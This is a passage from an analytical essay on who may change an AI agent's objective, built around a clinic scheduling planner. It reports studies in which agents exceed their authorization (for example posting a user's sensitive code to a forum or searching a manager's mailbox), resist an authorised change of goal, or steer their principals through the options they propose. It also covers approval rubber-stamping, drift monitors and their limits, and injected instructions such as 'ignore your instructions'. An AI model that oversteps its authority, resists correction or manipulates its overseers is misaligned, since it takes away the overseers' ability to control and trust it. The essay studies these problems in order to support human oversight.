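The principal should usually make the final decision about the objective, because somebody has to be accountable for it and an AI agent can't be. But this right protects the objective only if the principal carefully reviews each change, and in experiments people approve many things they should have refused. Agents also exceed their authority without asking.

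### Four answers

On the strictest view, only the principal may change the objective. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) defend this view in *The Ineliminable Anchor* by separating information from authority. If a manager explains that an "appointment" means a visit, the clinic's planner gets information about the existing objective, which a good written definition could also have provided. Lowering the target from 1,000 to 700 requires authority, which people hold under an institution's rules. Forecasting better than any manager would not give the planner that authority. Li and colleagues would therefore let AI analyse goals and advise on them, but leave the decision to the principal.

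They also want it to be clear who is responsible. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger they could claim a discounted fare after the trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, people who can no longer set or reset their goals have lost control, however well their systems work. Control also comes in levels, so a clinic can let its planner choose subgoals without losing control of the objective. Chin and colleagues require that humans can keep choosing and getting what they care about, but not that they control AI systems directly. Their argument therefore supports the principal's authority over important goals more than over every detail.

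A second answer is to let the agent propose a change and a person approve it. The agent is often the first to notice that an objective doesn't fit the facts, as SAGA did when its highest-scoring molecules looked less and less like drugs. The principal still decides, as in the first answer, but whoever writes the proposal picks the options and the figures. If the planner proposes 700, the managers will probably argue about 700 and may never ask what 1,000 would take.

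On the third answer, the agent may revise the objective within limits that the principal set beforehand. The clinic could let its planner choose any monthly target between 900 and 1,000, so 930 would be authorised even though no manager had picked it. This suits agents that replan many times a day, since no manager can consider every revision. But the limits have to be relative to the original baseline, because a cap on the size of each cut would still let repeated cuts lower the target indefinitely.

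The fourth answer is that the people the plan affects should have a say. Li and colleagues distinguish the principal from the beneficiaries, whose interests the system should serve, and leave it to society to judge whether the principal's standard is legitimate. Their view is compatible with the fourth answer but doesn't endorse it. The clinic example supports this answer because the patients with follow-up visits lose most if the planner drops the constraint, and none of them is the principal.

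In Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, groups that gained a share in the agency's decisions brought their own aims with them. The best-organised patients might do the same at the clinic. Giving patients the right to hear about a change and object before it takes effect seems safer than giving them a vote, because the managers would still make the decision and be accountable for the result.

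### What OpenAI's rules permit

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, combines the first three answers. It ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's fixed rules first, followed by the company's system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally defaults that the context can override. A later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank. The model's own messages and tool results have no authority. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), however, an October 2025 update lets models sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority if this fits what the user wants.

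Under this ranking, an agent can't change its objective by writing "target: 700" in its notes and reading it back a month later. A comment in a company's code such as "ignore your instructions" can't change it either. But the ranking helps only while the user's own words are still in the agent's context. After a compaction, the model's summary may be the only record of the user's instruction, and the agent has to rely on it.

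For longer tasks, the *Model Spec* requires the agent and the user to agree on a "scope of autonomy". This covers which subgoals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user asks the agent to book a business trip to London. The agent lists what it plans to book, proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks for corrections. After that, it can book without asking about each flight.

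The agent must ask before going outside the scope, even if it believes going further would serve the user best. Every scope has a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new one. Any agents it delegates to must work under the same scope. That rule would have protected the clinic's follow-up visits when the planner asked a second agent to find 300 slots without mentioning the constraint.

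People outside the conversation have much less influence. The model should prefer ways of working that disrupt them as little as possible, but they can't change the user's objective. OpenAI used public comments in revising the *Model Spec*, which gave some people a say in the general rules, though not in what any particular agent is trying to do.

OpenAI added the section on scope in September 2025. Its notes on the August 2026 update list no change to that section, though they mention a few unspecified small edits. The 2025 text acknowledges that the company's models do not yet fully follow the document. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents are expected to fill in missing details on their own, but the 2025 text leaves it difficult to decide what counts as a detail. For example, whether a nurse's phone call counts as an appointment could easily pass for one.

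### What is it worth to ask?

Even an agent that cares only about results has a reason to ask, according to an argument from game theory. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, a robot decides whether to leave a human able to switch it off. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the robot does better to defer if the human judges correctly and the robot is uncertain whether its action serves the human's goal.

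The same reasoning applies to a single revision. Suppose an agent is considering a change to the objective that has a 60 per cent chance of being good, worth +10 to the principal, and a 40 per cent chance of being bad, worth −20. If the agent makes the change without asking, the expected value is:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Leaving the objective alone is worth 0. A perfect judge would approve the change if it is good and refuse it if it is bad, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, minus whatever value is lost by asking. The agent gains by asking because the judge can tell whether the change is good, which the agent can't.

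Real judges make mistakes in both directions. If g is the share of good changes that the judge approves and b the share of bad ones, then:

value of asking = 6g − 8b − cost of asking

The 8 is the chance of a bad change (0.4) times the harm it does (20). If a judge approves every good change and 60 per cent of the bad ones, asking is worth 1.2 before subtracting the burden of asking. If the judge approves 75 per cent of the bad changes, asking is worth nothing, and the principal would do as well to forbid all changes. If the judge approves everything, the value falls back to −2, the same as if the agent had never asked.

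Such rubber-stamping may be worse than not asking, because it leaves a record that a person approved the change. Li and colleagues note that operators who lack the evidence, time or power to judge can end up as "moral crumple zones", taking more than their share of the blame.

The calculation also depends on how sure the agent is. If it puts the chance of a good change at 95 per cent, acting alone is worth 8.5 and asking a perfect judge is worth 9.5, so acting alone is better if the drawbacks of asking outweigh a gain of just 1. That is the best argument for letting agents make some changes by themselves. However, the 95 per cent is the agent's own estimate, and agents can be badly overconfident, as the one in Park and Choi's pilot was.

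The calculation also leaves out the harm that waiting can do. If a burst pipe closes half the clinic's rooms, a planner that keeps booking 1,000 appointments will book patients into closed rooms, so leaving the objective alone is no longer worth 0. The clinic should decide in advance what the planner may do when nobody answers. For example, it could let the planner pause new bookings, because staff can easily resume them, but not let it lower the target.

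### How often people approve the wrong thing

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake, focusing on requests that look harmless alone. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and, several steps later, asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the agent may send files, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

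Eighty volunteers, split into four groups that saw different amounts of information, each judged 12 requests. Half of the requests broke the user's original instruction. The last column applies the formula above to each group's results, leaving out any cost of asking.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Value of asking in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.1 |
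| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.9 |
| Those details, the original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 2.7 |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 3.2 |

With an ordinary approval prompt, people approved more than half of the bad requests, close to the 60 per cent in the example. Better information roughly tripled the value of asking for approval. Most of the improvement came from showing people more, including the user's original request. Spelling out the combined effect may have reduced bad approvals by a further 7.9 points after adjustment, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

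Reviewers found the better prompts, which spelled out the effect, more demanding, and their median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for the short description. Half the requests were bad, which probably kept people more alert than they would be at work, where a bad request might come once a week. Sending a file is also simpler than changing a clinic's target, so the last column is only a rough guide.

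Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems worked together. The combinations did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the two working alone. A person checking a good AI system can miss its errors and also overrule it when it is right.

This is a serious objection to human approval when the question has a right answer. Whether a file contains raw invoices is a question of fact, so the clinic should leave it to whichever person or program answers most reliably. The objection is weaker when the question is what to aim for. If the managers would rather have 700 appointments than make the nurses work every weekend, a better forecaster can tell them what they would be giving up, but it has no better claim to make the choice.

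### Why reviewers stop looking

Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects over about seven months in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent from the first tenth of their reviews to the last.

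Habit seems to explain at least part of the rise in approval of the agents' code. The reviewers who became more approving were also the ones whose comments fell most, and approval of code written by people in the same projects went down over the period. Reviews also came later, after a median of 13.5 hours instead of 3.9, which looks more like a growing backlog than closer reading. But the agents may also have written better code by the end, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly.

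Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also report clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about how agents handled people's files and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users had turned on a mode that allows everything because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files.

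Asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe, because a tired reviewer misses more bad actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a program that sends a reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500, and finds that safety is greatest when the agent asks about less than everything. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, of which ten are bad. If it asks about all 500 and the tired reviewer misses 60 per cent of the bad ones, six get through. Now suppose a filter sends the reviewer only 50 requests, including nine of the ten bad actions, and the reviewer, now fresher, misses 20 per cent of those nine. About three bad actions get through: one that the filter missed and about two that the reviewer missed.

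These numbers are invented, and a filter that missed half the bad actions would lose the advantage. But changes to the goal or a constraint should be rare compared with ordinary actions, so the clinic can ask about all of them if it stops asking about every text reminder.

### Do rules set beforehand work better?

Setting limits in advance should spare people repeated approval prompts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second left the decisions to an AI reviewer, and a third first set rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting,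 and reading private information.

The group that set rules did worst, with about 60 per cent of the overreaching actions going through, compared with 46 per cent under the AI reviewer and 40 per cent when people approved each action. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the time people saved was not reliably more than the time they spent setting the rules.

Most of the overreaching actions came through the "ask" rule, which people chose 114 times out of 140. The rule postponed the decision, and people usually approved the action when the prompt arrived. Of the 148 overreaching actions in this group, people approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

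Choosing "ask" was reasonable given the categories, though. The assigned work and the overreach both involved sending, spending and deleting, so "never" would have blocked actions the user wanted. A rule about kinds of action can't specify which actions belong to the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* also observes that an agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond what the user intended. Limits on an objective might work better, because "between 900 and 1,000 appointments, and no fewer follow-up visits" describes the result the clinic wants. Yan's study didn't test such limits.

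The user and the model could also agree on a plan before work begins. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking can show its plan at the start so that the user can redirect it, and the London trip example in the *Model Spec* works in much the same way. This should catch early misunderstandings, but it helps less with replanning because the user who approved the original plan hasn't seen the later ones.

### Agents that don't ask

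All four answers assume that an agent keeps to the authority it has. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption with 286 simulated tasks based on 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. In one task, the user asks an agent to find the cause of a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the answer but also posts some of the user's sensitive code in a forum reply.

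Four models from different companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, attempted every task in three agent programs at two levels of reasoning. They exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent depending on the combination, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall. Nearly all the runs that overstepped also completed the task, so a user who checked only the result would often have been satisfied.

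Zhang and colleagues' study doesn't support their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. They built the tasks around situations in which agents had already overstepped, so the rate in ordinary work could be much lower. It could also be higher on long jobs, since each run was limited to five minutes. The study is more informative about what causes agents to overstep. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6 per cent). Developers have probably worked harder to protect agents against malicious instructions.

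A simulated user was available throughout to answer questions and refuse improper proposals. Agents consulted this user before finishing in 31.8 per cent of runs. They overstepped in 14.0 per cent of the runs where they consulted the user and 21.6 per cent of the runs where they didn't. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the program, the level of reasoning and the field of work. Asking still may not be the reason agents overstepped less, because they might ask mostly in tasks where the boundary is obvious.

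More capable agents are not clearly better at staying within their authorization. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that each contained a tempting shortcut, such as searching a manager's mailbox to improve a routine email. The models that completed more than 90 per cent of the tasks overstepped in 43 to 61 per cent of their runs. The model that overstepped least did so in 3 per cent of its runs, but it completed only 27 per cent of the tasks.

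Cao and colleagues infer that more capable agents overstep more often, while Zhang and colleagues found no link between how many tasks an agent completes and how often it oversteps. The choice of models may explain the difference. Cao and colleagues included weak models that seldom got far enough to have an opportunity to overstep. Three of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested completed about 95 per cent of the tasks, which left little variation in success from which to detect a link.

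Another reason the rates are high is that Cao and colleagues kept a task only if agents had overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs. Some of the boundaries were unwritten professional norms, so people could disagree about whether an agent had crossed them.

### When the task itself changes

If agents don't reliably ask, something else has to stop them. Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, points out that an agent can keep a legitimate goal and still invent workarounds that exceed the authority it was given for the original task. Soto proposes that the surrounding system should authorise the work again whenever the task changes materially, so that the agent's drive to finish doesn't determine what it is allowed to do. The support agent that set out to fix one user's login and ended up rewriting the password policy would have had to stop for new authorisation before changing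 the policy.

Hossain and colleagues tested a program that does something similar. It records the agent's actions, traces which files came from which sources, and compares each important action with the user's original instruction. It caught 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, including those it lacked the evidence to judge, one agent caused a forbidden effect in 5.0 per cent of attempts, down from 43.3 per cent, and completed only slightly less of its legitimate work.

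Soto's proposal depends on what counts as a material change. In the clinic, a material change should include any change to the target, the definition of an appointment, or the protection of follow-up visits. A refusal might also count, because according to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for another route when someone denies them permission. The comparison has to be with the last version the principal authorised, not the previous plan.

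### A principal who comes to agree

Suppose the clinic's planner follows every rule. Each month it reports the shortfall honestly, proposes a target 5 per cent lower and gives sensible reasons, and the managers approve. After a year the target has fallen from 1,000 to 540. This isn't objective drift, because the managers are the principal and they decided on every change, but none of them ever chose 540 over 1,000.

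This is the hardest case for the view that only the principal decides, because the managers still have their authority but what they want has changed. Chin and colleagues list replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a way people can lose control, and they think AI far short of superintelligence can contribute to such losses. The off-switch argument doesn't help much either, since it relies on a judge who knows what is good independently of the agent. If the managers' standard shifts to follow the planner's suggestions, they will approve nearly everything it proposes, so asking them adds little.

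The *Model Spec* forbids models from pursuing their own goals and says they should push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests. These rules address deliberate steering and flattery, but they don't prevent an agent from influencing people through what it measures, which options it lists and how often it raises the subject.

But people change what they want in response to advice, and often they should. The mathematicians who worked with AlphaEvolve changed what they asked for after seeing its results, and they were right to. The managers may likewise have learned that 1,000 appointments would exhaust the staff. To judge their change of objective, we need to know whether they learned something they could confirm without the planner or only got used to smaller numbers.

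A few precautions would help to tell these apart, although they are untested here. The managers could write down the lowest target they would accept before reading the planner's proposal. They could also vote once a year on the total change from the original baseline, because people who accept twelve cuts of 5 per cent might refuse one cut of 46 per cent. Finally, they could ask the affected patients, who haven't spent a year reading the planner's reports. That is a reason to favour the fourth answer, apart from fairness.

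### An agent that will not change

An agent can also stick too firmly to its objective, as Qwen3-235B did when researchers rewrote its goal in the simulated fund. Li and colleagues leave open whether an authorised change still takes effect once a system is running.

The off-switch argument suggests that some ways of preventing drift could make an agent harder to correct. The robot in that argument lets the human switch it off because it is unsure whether it is doing what the human wants. If training made an agent certain of its objective, it would see no benefit in being corrected. Developers can instead require the agent to accept correction whatever it believes, as the *Model Spec* does when it forbids models to evade shutdown, but then the agent obeys only because of the rule.

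A model can resist drift and still accept a change of objective, at least in simple settings. GPT-5.1 did both in the simulated fund, and it ignored a user who contradicted its system prompt. It was therefore easy to redirect through the system prompt and hard to redirect through user messages, which is what the principal wants, provided the right person can write the system prompt. A clinic manager who can only type messages to the planner might find that the software company has more authority over the target than she does.

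An agent also needs a way to recognise who is authorised to change its objective. Siu and colleagues require approval from an authenticated source, and the *Model Spec* tells models to ask before taking actions with significant downsides if they can't tell where an instruction came from. If the clinic accepts changes only through one channel that the managers control, the planner can treat any other instruction as advice, including an urgent notice pasted into a referral letter.

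The change then has to reach all the work already under way. If the managers restore the protection for follow-up visits, a second agent may still be cancelling them under last week's instructions, and the old target may remain in the planner's notes. The clinic could test for this in advance by changing a minor constraint and checking the next day whether the planner and the other agents have adjusted.

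## How can a change of objective be detected and audited?

An auditor can detect a change of objective by comparing an agent's actions against an authorised statement of the objective that the agent can't edit. The agent's own reports aren't enough, because an agent whose objective has changed can produce the same report as one whose objective hasn't. Automatic detectors can suggest where to look, but they also raise alarms when the principal has changed the objective on purpose.

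### Setting up the audit

Before the clinic's planner starts work, the managers save the original baseline in a file that the planner can read but not change. They put each part of the objective on its own line.

| Part of the objective | Original baseline |
|---|---|
| Goal | 1,000 extra first appointments a month |
| Measure | A new patient sees a clinician in person |
| Constraint | At least 2,000 follow-up visits a month, as before |

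Separate lines make omissions easy to spot, whereas a paragraph can lose its clause about follow-up visits and still read well. A simple program can also detect a missing line. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes a similar program for software, which checks the code against a written specification whenever someone saves a change and blocks the change if the two disagree. It deliberately uses no language model, so the same code always gets the same result. But a simple program can't tell whether a reworded definition of "appointment" still means the same thing, so someone has to read every line whose wording has changed.

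When the managers change the objective, they add an entry to a log with the old wording, the new wording, the date, the reason and the name of whoever decided. Nobody deletes old entries, and the baseline plus these entries gives the current authorised objective. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proposes a similar log for teams of agents, in which one component decides on the changes that the other agents propose and records each decision, including refusals, with the reason. Refusals should be kept because anyone reviewing the managers' approval of a target of 700 should know if the planner had already proposed it five months in a row.

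*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends chaining the log entries so that tampering can be detected. Each entry contains a short code computed from the previous entry, so an altered entry no longer matches the code in the next one. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the codes, so the paper also suggests registering them with an outside body. A small clinic could get much of the same protection by emailing each new entry to its board.

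### Which comparison catches which change

Each month the auditor compares the new plan with the last plan, the current authorised objective and the original baseline. The auditor also checks the clinic's booking records against the current authorised objective. Suppose the planner starts counting nurses' phone calls as appointments in the fourth month, and leaves the constraint on follow-up visits out of its summary in the sixth. The table shows which comparisons would reveal a difference.

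| What happened | Last plan | Current authorised objective | Original baseline | Booking records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner starts counting calls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The summary omits the constraint, but nobody has cut any visits yet | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The planner copies either change into the next month's plan and acts on it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The managers later approve counting calls | No | No | Yes | No |
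| The plan keeps the constraint, but a second agent cuts follow-up visits | No | No | No | Yes |

Comparing each plan with the previous one reveals a change only once. If the auditor is away that month, the next two plans compared will match because both contain the change. Comparing each plan with the current authorised objective will keep revealing the change until the planner corrects it or the managers approve it.

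After the managers approve counting calls, the plan differs only from the original baseline. This difference is no longer drift, but people who remember the original promise of 1,000 visits may want to know about it. The auditor can check the log to see who approved the change and why. If the log has no entry, somebody has altered the authorised version without permission. Comparing the plan with the original baseline also reveals the total effect of many small approved cuts, such as the fall from 1,000 appointments to 540.

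In the last row, every document is in order, and only the bookings show that the clinic now provides 1,700 follow-up visits instead of 2,000. The auditor should take the number of visits from the booking system, because the planner may have copied the old figure into its report.

Cao and colleagues used a similar check on behaviour when they tested agents for overstepping. They listed the actions that would cross a boundary in each task, and a program compared the agent's actions with the list. A language model separately judged whether the agent had completed the task, using a record that left out the forbidden steps, so that a good result couldn't excuse them. Most of the overstepping was collecting too much data early in a run. That often leaves no trace in the finished work, so someone who reads only the agent's final email would miss it. But the program detects only the violations on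 its list, so an auditor who forgot to list follow-up visits would miss their loss.

Once the auditor has found a change, the clinic needs to know what the planner has done since. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) proposes working backwards through an agent's steps until they consistently serve the goal again, then listing everything the agent has altered since that point. The clinic's list would include the 300 cancelled follow-up visits.

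### When the record can't settle the question

Suppose the planner's record contains only monthly totals. At one clinic, 1,000 new patients came in, while at another, 700 came in and nurses called 300. Both records show 1,000 appointments, so a monitor that uses only the record must give the same result for both clinics and will be wrong about one of them.

Li and colleagues prove more generally that if two possible runs leave the same record but only one has drifted, no monitor that reads only that record can judge both correctly. A more capable model or a panel of ten models can't overcome this limit, because they all receive the same information.

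How much the proof matters depends on whether such pairs of runs exist, and Li and colleagues accept that designers have to establish this for each system. They give the example of a coding agent that has to update service A and reaches it through an alias. If the alias points to service B instead, all the agent's commands and the replies to them could look the same. An ordinary program could tell the two cases apart if it had reliable information about which service was answering. In the clinic, the front desk could record whether each patient came in or got a call.

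The missing information can therefore come from a database or a sensor. The proof doesn't show that a human has to read the record, and Li and colleagues don't claim that it does. Their argument for human judgement is based on who has the authority to set the objective.

Most records contain some evidence of drift without settling the matter. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates the best accuracy that any monitor can achieve from one record:

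highest accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

Accuracy here is the average of the share of sound runs that the monitor passes and the share of bad runs that it catches. The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the records of sound runs differ from those of bad runs. It is 0 if both kinds of run produce each record equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same record. When TV is 0, a monitor can only guess, so its accuracy is 50 per cent. When TV is 0.4, the best possible accuracy is 70 per cent.

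Xu tested how close language models come to this limit. A user asked an assistant for one of their own personal details, and the monitor had to decide whether the assistant had revealed another customer's instead. In the easiest version, the wrong detail was also a different kind of information, such as a blood group instead of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, while nine language models averaged 60.9 per cent. In another test, telling the models to check whether the detail was the right kind raised their average from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent.

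When the wrong detail was plausible, the models needed to know the right answer. They averaged 68.2 per cent when given the correct detail without instructions for comparing it, and all six models in this test scored 100 per cent when they also had the instructions.

The models tested were fairly old (the strongest were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4), and newer ones might notice a blood group in an address without help, but the limit applies to any model. The results also suggest auditing with a model by giving it the authorised objective and asking whether each line of the new plan matches it, rather than asking whether the planner seems to have drifted.

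### What nobody can certify in advance

Li and colleagues' second result is about predicting drift. They show that no program can determine for every AI system whether that system will keep its goal forever, even if the program can read the system's full description.

No general method can determine, for every agent, whether it will keep its goal forever. For any computer program, one can build an agent that simulates the program one instruction at a time while doing its assigned work, and switches to a different goal if the program ever stops. This agent keeps its goal forever exactly when the program runs forever. A method that worked for every agent would therefore solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can do this.

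This rules out only a test that covers all such agents, looks ahead without limit and always gives the right answer. It doesn't rule out a test that sometimes answers "unknown", covers a narrower class of agents or estimates how likely drift is. A test could also look ahead a fixed number of steps, which a computer could in principle simulate.

Li and colleagues conclude that oversight has to continue while a system is running. They are right about today's agents, but the halting problem is a weak reason, because it concerns unbounded running time and a clinic only needs to know what its planner will do over the next year. The greater practical difficulty is that nobody can simulate the clinic's patients, staff and referral letters well enough to predict how the planner will respond to them.

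### How far apart the checks can be

Li and colleagues also derive a rule for how often to check. They divide the work into units, such as one edit-and-test cycle by a coding agent or one monthly revision in the clinic. If each unit has a probability of at least p of being correct when all the units before it were correct, then the probability that L units in a row are all correct is at least pᴸ.

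The principal chooses τ, the lowest acceptable probability that everything between two checks is correct. So pᴸ must be at least τ. Taking logarithms gives L × ln p ≥ ln τ. Because p is less than 1, ln p is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality, so L can be at most ln τ ÷ ln p. Rounding down gives the longest allowed interval:

L* = ⌊ln τ ÷ ln p⌋

| Reliability of each unit (p) | Required reliability between checks (τ) | Longest interval (L*) |
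|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 13 units |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 2 units |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 68 units |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 10 units |

If the clinic's planner gets 95 per cent of its monthly revisions right, the managers could wait 13 months between checks if they accept roughly even odds that something has gone wrong. To be 90 per cent sure that nothing has, they have to check every two months. For the same 90 per cent confidence, an equally reliable agent that replans every ten minutes would need a check every 20 minutes.

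The rule depends heavily on p, which is hard to measure. Being 95 per cent confident that p is at least 0.99 would require checking about 300 units in a row and finding no errors, assuming that the units are independent. Replacing the model would restart the count. A coding agent might complete 300 units in a week, but a monthly planner would take 25 years. Establishing with the same confidence that p is at least 0.95 would require about 60 units without an error, which would still take the monthly planner five years.

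The risk may also vary from one unit to the next. Li and colleagues cite METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, which succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 55 minutes and 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take about 20 minutes. If every minute carried the same risk, the longer task length would be about 3.1 times the shorter one (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8). The actual ratio is 2.75, which is fairly close.

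METR measured whether the model completed its tasks, not whether it kept to its constraints. An agent is most likely to lose a constraint when it summarises its record or hands work to another agent. Checking after each of these events probably makes more sense than checking at equal intervals. Li and colleagues also recommend a check before any irreversible action.

### How much risk is left

A check helps only if it leads to a correction. Let q be the lowest probability that a check finds and repairs an error when there is one. The chance that a stretch of L units is still wrong after its check is then at most (1 − pᴸ) × (1 − q). Over k checks, the chance that at least one leaves an error behind is limited by:

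risk ≤ 1 − [1 − (1 − pᴸ) × (1 − q)]ᵏ

Li and colleagues use a job of 100 units with p = 0.95 and q = 0.99. The risk is at most 3.83 per cent with eight checks, one every 13 units, and at most 0.99 per cent with a single check at the end. They warn against concluding that checking less often is safer. Both figures are upper limits, and the first includes errors that a later check repairs.

The assumption about q is a bigger problem, because the calculation gives the final check the same 99 per cent chance of success as a check after 13 units. With p at 0.95, the guaranteed chance of getting through 100 units without an error is only 0.6 per cent, so the final reviewer may have to correct a mistake in almost every job. By then other work may depend on the mistake, and the patients may have missed their visits. If the final check succeeded only 90 per cent of the time, its limit would be 9.9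 per cent, well above the limit for eight checks at 99 per cent.

A q of 0.99 is also optimistic for human reviewers. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the exact details of a request, the original instruction and a full log still approved 32.5 per cent of the bad requests. With q at 0.675, the limit for eight checks rises to about 75 per cent. They also refused 12.5 per cent of the good requests, and the formula doesn't allow for checks that spoil correct work. The clinic could use the spacing rule as a rough guide, but it shouldn't treat the 3.83 per cent as an estimate of its own risk.

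### What automatic detectors compare

Drift detectors can run between checks, but they compare different things. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* introduces the Intent Drift Score, which combines signals about the meaning, structure and timing of a conversation into one number. Its correlation with human ratings is above 0.82, so it ranks conversations much as people do, and it detects drift earlier than common measures of text overlap. But a user can't work out from the correlation what score should trigger an alarm, or how many conversations without drift would trigger it.

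*Drift No More?* (2025) measures how far a model's likely replies depart from those of a reference model. It also measures similarity in meaning and uses a judging model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each reply fits the original task. The departure from the reference model levelled off, while the other two measures stayed stable or improved slightly. A model can evidently differ from a reference without doing its task worse, so a detector that relies on such differences may raise an alarm when the objective hasn't changed.

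*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) introduces a detector for AI agents in banks. The bank approves a baseline, which for the riskiest agents consists of at least 500 samples of their reasoning, and the detector measures how far later reasoning departs from it. In a simulation with 17 agents, a common way of setting the alarm threshold caused the detector to flag about 90 per cent of the sound agents in the riskiest class, because of a mismatch in sample size. With a threshold that allowed for this mismatch, the detector passed every sound agent and caught every drifting one.

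Real agents are unlikely to separate this clearly. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore use a two-stage response, so that a single alarm never leads to an irreversible step. A person can then judge whether the agent had good grounds to reason differently before anyone excludes it.

A detector's baseline can also drift. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) compares users' prompts with sample texts that represent wanted and unwanted work. When a user marks an alarm as false, the program proposes adding the prompt to the wanted samples. Adding it prevents the same false alarm from recurring, but if the user was wrong, the detector becomes less likely to flag similar cases, much as a new baseline hid cost growth in weapons programmes. The program tests the old and new samples against each other, which limits the damage if the test itself stays the same.

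### False alarms

A detector that compares an agent only with its first instructions will treat every authorised change as drift. When Menon and colleagues changed the simulated fund's goal partway through, they avoided this by counting an agent as having adopted the new goal if its average drift score against the old one was above 0.8. A detector therefore needs the current authorised objective, so it depends on someone keeping the log up to date.

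Even with the right objective, a language model acting as judge makes mistakes. *DART* (2026) reports error rates for a related task, judging whether a model's explanations had become more harmful after training. In a test of 200 cases, the judge DeepSeek-Chat flagged 82 of the 102 that people considered harmful and 15 of the other 98, so about 85 per cent of the cases it flagged were correct.

That figure is high partly because half the cases were harmful. Suppose a judge with the same error rates checks 1,000 plans, of which ten have drifted. It correctly flags eight of the ten but also wrongly flags about 152 of the other 990. With only one correct alarm in 20, a reviewer will probably stop reading the flagged plans closely. A judge like this is better suited to choosing which plans a person should read first.

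Comparing fewer details reduces false alarms but misses more real problems. In one of Xu's tests, monitors ran the same request twice and compared the replies. When they compared only the detail the user had asked for, they missed 98.6 per cent of the leaks elsewhere in the reply, but when they compared everything, they flagged 75.7 per cent of the clean replies. Similarly, an auditor who checks only a plan's target will miss a lost constraint, while one who queries every changed word will spend time on minor changes such as Saturday openings and text reminders. The separate list of goal, measures and constraints limits the comparison to what matters.

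### Written objectives in software teams

Many programmers already give their agents a written specification. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners and examined 266 active public projects. Agents usually drafted the specifications, and most people who used tools built by others read only parts of them or left the review to other agents. In the public projects, 98.3 per cent of specification files had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5 per cent of the comments on particular lines. People may have discussed the files elsewhere, but these habits are a poor basis for an audit. If an agent wrote the specification and the principal never read it properly, an auditor who uses it as the baseline is comparing the agent's work with the agent's own reading of the task.

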